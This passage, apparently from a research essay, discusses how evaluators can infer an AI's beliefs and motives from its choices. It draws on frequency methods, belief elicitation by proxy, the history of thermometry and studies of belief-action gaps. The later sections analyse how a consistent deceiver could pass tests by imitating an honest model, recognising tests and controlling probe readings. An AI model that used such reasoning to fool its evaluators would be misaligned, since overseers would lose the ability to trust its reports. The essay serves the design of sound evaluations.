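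This seems to contradict the case of the careful optimist and the careless pessimist, two AIs that shipped the same code although one put the chance of a flaw at 20% and the other at 60%. A simplified example shows how frequencies can help. Suppose both AIs review many pieces of code with a scanner that flags 80% of flawed code and 20% of safe code. Both ship what the scanner passes and hold what it flags, so they still agree on every piece. But an AI that thinks a share *p* of the code is flawed expects the scanner to flag a share of

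0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

The optimist would hold 32% of the code and the pessimist 56%. If the AI holds 32%, the evaluator concludes that *p* is 0.2, without needing to see the flags themselves. She already knew from the AI's other choices that probability times utility was −0.6 for flawed code and 0.8 for safe code, so she can divide by the probabilities and find that the utilities are −3 and 1.

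The weak point is inferring what the AI expected from how often it holds code. That rate also depends on how much of the code is really flawed. If the true share is 20%, the pessimist will also hold 32% of the code, and the evaluator will mistake it for the optimist. So she has to assume that the AI's expectations match the real frequencies. That assumption is reasonable for an AI with long experience of the same kind of code, but it rules out the false beliefs that an evaluator may most want to find.

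*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reviews economics papers on discrimination and finds that fewer than 7% consider the possibility that people's beliefs about a group are wrong. It shows, both in theory and by experiment, that researchers who ignore this possibility will mistake false beliefs for prejudice. The equivalent mistake with an AI would be to infer a bad motive from an honest error. The paper examines three remedies: varying how much information people get, asking them what they believe, and giving them accurate information. The third is attractive for AI evaluators because behaviour that stops once the AI knows the facts probably came from a false belief, but it works only if the AI believes what they tell it.

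The method suits AI systems better than people in one respect, because it needs many independent choices. Evaluators can run a model from the same starting point as often as their budget allows, but nobody can make a manager hire for the same job a thousand times.

### Asking about something the agent has no stake in

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a method that needs only a few answers. In his example, we want to know how likely a woman thinks her husband is to recover from paralysis caused by Guillain-Barré syndrome. Her bets won't show this, because extra money is worth more to her if he recovers and can enjoy it with her.

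Suppose her husband enters a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once his health is known, she has no reason to care which he took, so ordinary payments for accuracy should work for these two questions. She answers 80% and 40%. If *r* is her overall degree of belief that he will recover, her answers must average out to the 50% that she knows to be correct:

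0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5,

which gives *r* = 0.25. That figure includes the help he may get from the drug. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the probability of the placebo is 0.5, so without the drug she gives him a 10% chance. This is the belief we were looking for.

Tsakas assumes that the woman doesn't care which treatment her husband had once the outcome is known. This is easier to defend than the assumption it replaces, that she doesn't care whether he recovers, which would be absurd. She must also accept the 50% figure and believe that the drug has an effect and the placebo has none.

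An evaluator could try this with the code reviewer. She might pick one of two programming tools at random to write the code. She would then ask the reviewer which tool probably wrote the code if it is flawed, and which probably wrote it if it is safe. The reviewer has no obvious reason to care about the tools.

But an AI may care what the evaluator concludes. If the wife wanted us to think her more hopeful, she could answer 60% instead of 80% to the first question. We would then calculate that *r* is 0.5 and that she gives her husband a 40% chance without the drug. She has to understand the calculation to do this, and if we paid her for accuracy, the false answer would lower her expected payment. The method would therefore work best on an AI that doesn't understand what the questions are for, but a highly capable AI probably would understand.

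### How scientists learned to trust thermometers

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar problem that scientists once had with temperature. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to compare its expansion with the true temperature, but to know the true temperature they needed a thermometer they already trusted.

People could tell by touch that some things were hotter than others, and early instruments agreed with touch well enough to be believed. The instruments then proved more consistent than touch, and people used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, but a thermometer shows that the water hasn't changed.

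In the 1840s the French scientist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed more closely, so he preferred them. Thermometers that disagree can't all be right, though agreement didn't prove that the air thermometers were accurate.

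Evaluators can work in the same way, starting with statements about Paris and penguins, which nearly any model has reason to get right, and using them to build a rough probe. Where the probe and the model's reports disagree, evaluators can look for a third kind of evidence, such as what the model does with its own files, and correct whichever was wrong. The improved probe may then reveal problems in the original labels. The starting point doesn't have to be certain as long as later evidence can overturn it.

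An important difference from thermometers is that several tests of an AI may agree because the AI wanted them to. Regnault's check can expose bad instruments, but it can't rule out that the AI is good at satisfying all the tests.

### Are language models coherent enough?

Joint inference also needs a subject with fairly stable beliefs and preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) offers some evidence that language models have them. It had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single utility function more closely. This is encouraging for applying Ramsey's method, but the models were only stating choices between hypothetical outcomes, so a model could fake them without losing anything.

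The evidence on whether models act on their stated beliefs is mixed. Smolin and Wilder found a close match in the best models they studied, but they also cite a paper by Pal and colleagues (2025) titled "Large Language Model Confidences Don't Align With Their Actions". The title of another paper they cite, by Chen and colleagues, states that language models "are not (consistently) Bayesian", which would be a problem for Lu's method. These results don't have to conflict, since a model could act on its stated beliefs when screening patients but not when placing bets. Evaluators would need to check the match in the setting that concerns them.

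A mismatch between belief and action is also hard to interpret without considering motives. To say that an action doesn't fit a belief, a researcher needs some view of how good each available action would be if the belief were true. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore uses both a definition of belief and a procedure for estimating value.

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that some code will run. We offer it a bet that wins 1 point if the code runs and loses 2 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, but the model declines. Perhaps its real degree of belief is below 2/3, the break-even point. Perhaps it is more averse to losing points than we assumed, and weighs losing 2 more than four times as heavily as winning 1. It may also have changed its mind after answering, or be inconsistent.

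We can narrow this down by offering the model the same stakes on a random draw that it knows it has an 80% chance of winning. If it refuses that bet too, it probably dislikes losses. If it accepts, its attitude to losses can't explain why it refused the bet on the code, and the stated 80% looks doubtful, unless the model cares about the code for some other reason. Repeating both offers several times would show how much of its behaviour is noise.

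Sometimes no combination of belief and motive predicts a model's choices well. The definition that Smolin and Wilder take from Goldstein and Lederman implies that we then shouldn't attribute beliefs and desires to the model, at least for that kind of choice. This result is still useful to an evaluator, because a system that can't keep its answers consistent with its actions would have trouble carrying out a long deception, though it might be dangerous in other ways.

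### The consistent deceiver

The main objection to joint verification is that all the evidence will be consistent with a good enough deceiver. Smith and colleagues mention a common argument for interpretability, that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to distinguish from a completely honest model by its behaviour. If the schemer can also control what a probe reads, it would be just as difficult to distinguish by its internal states.

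The objection is correct as mathematics. After any number of independent tests, the odds that the AI is honest are

initial odds × (the chance of the first result if honest / the chance if deceptive) × (the same ratio for the second result) × ...

If a deceptive AI always does what an honest AI would do, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds that the AI is honest stay at their initial value however much of its behavior we observe.

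The usual reply is that each added test makes the imitation harder. The deceiver has to work out what an honest AI would say, act as if it believed it, and keep its internal readings consistent with both. Some of this requires the deceiver to accept losses. In the experiment with the files, for example, it could pass off flawed code as safe only by running the code and risking the files. It also has to recognise each test, because a deceiver that behaved honestly even when nobody was checking would do no harm.

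The strength of this reply depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose the probability that the AI is honest is 0.47, as it was after the probe read "believes safe", and that an honest AI passes every further test. The table shows the probability that the AI is honest after it passes them all.

| Chance that a deceiver passes each test | After 10 independent tests | After 100 independent tests | After 100 tests that it passes or fails together |
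|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | Nearly 1 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Ten tests are quite informative against a clumsy deceiver but almost useless against one that fails only one test in a hundred, though a hundred tests would help there. In the last column, the deceiver recognizes either all the tests or none of them, so a hundred tests are no more informative than one. This could easily happen if the same team wrote all the tests in the same style, which seems to be how Gemini recognized the MASK prompts as tests.

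So the reply works only if the tests are varied enough for a deceiver to make separate mistakes. Evaluators don't know in advance how often a deceiver will make them, but they can estimate this by running the same tests on models they have trained to deceive. However, a model that becomes deceptive by itself might be better at it, and more capable models belong further down the table. Joint verification can therefore justify a good deal of confidence that a model with modest abilities is honest, but much less confidence that a model that understands its evaluators well is.

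### Testing behaviour alone

Evaluators could try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring beliefs and motives and predicting what an AI will do only from what it has done in a wide range of situations.

This is sensible in familiar situations. Tsakas makes the same point about the paralysed man's wife. Many combinations of belief and utility fit her choices among insurance policies, and all of them give the same prediction about which policy she will buy next, so an insurer can use whichever is most convenient. But predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires knowing how likely she really thinks her husband is to recover.

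Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates in winter, as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. This description is useful even if the bear has no such thought, because it helps us predict what the bear might do as the climate warms, which a record of past winters alone doesn't. The prediction could be wrong, but avoiding the word "belief" wouldn't make the bear easier to predict.

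An evaluator who relies on behaviour alone also has to decide which new situations are similar enough to the ones she has tested. Two servers may look identical to her even though the AI treats one as a test and the other as real because of a date in a log file. If she sorts her tests by what the AI is likely to notice and infer, she is already making assumptions about its beliefs.
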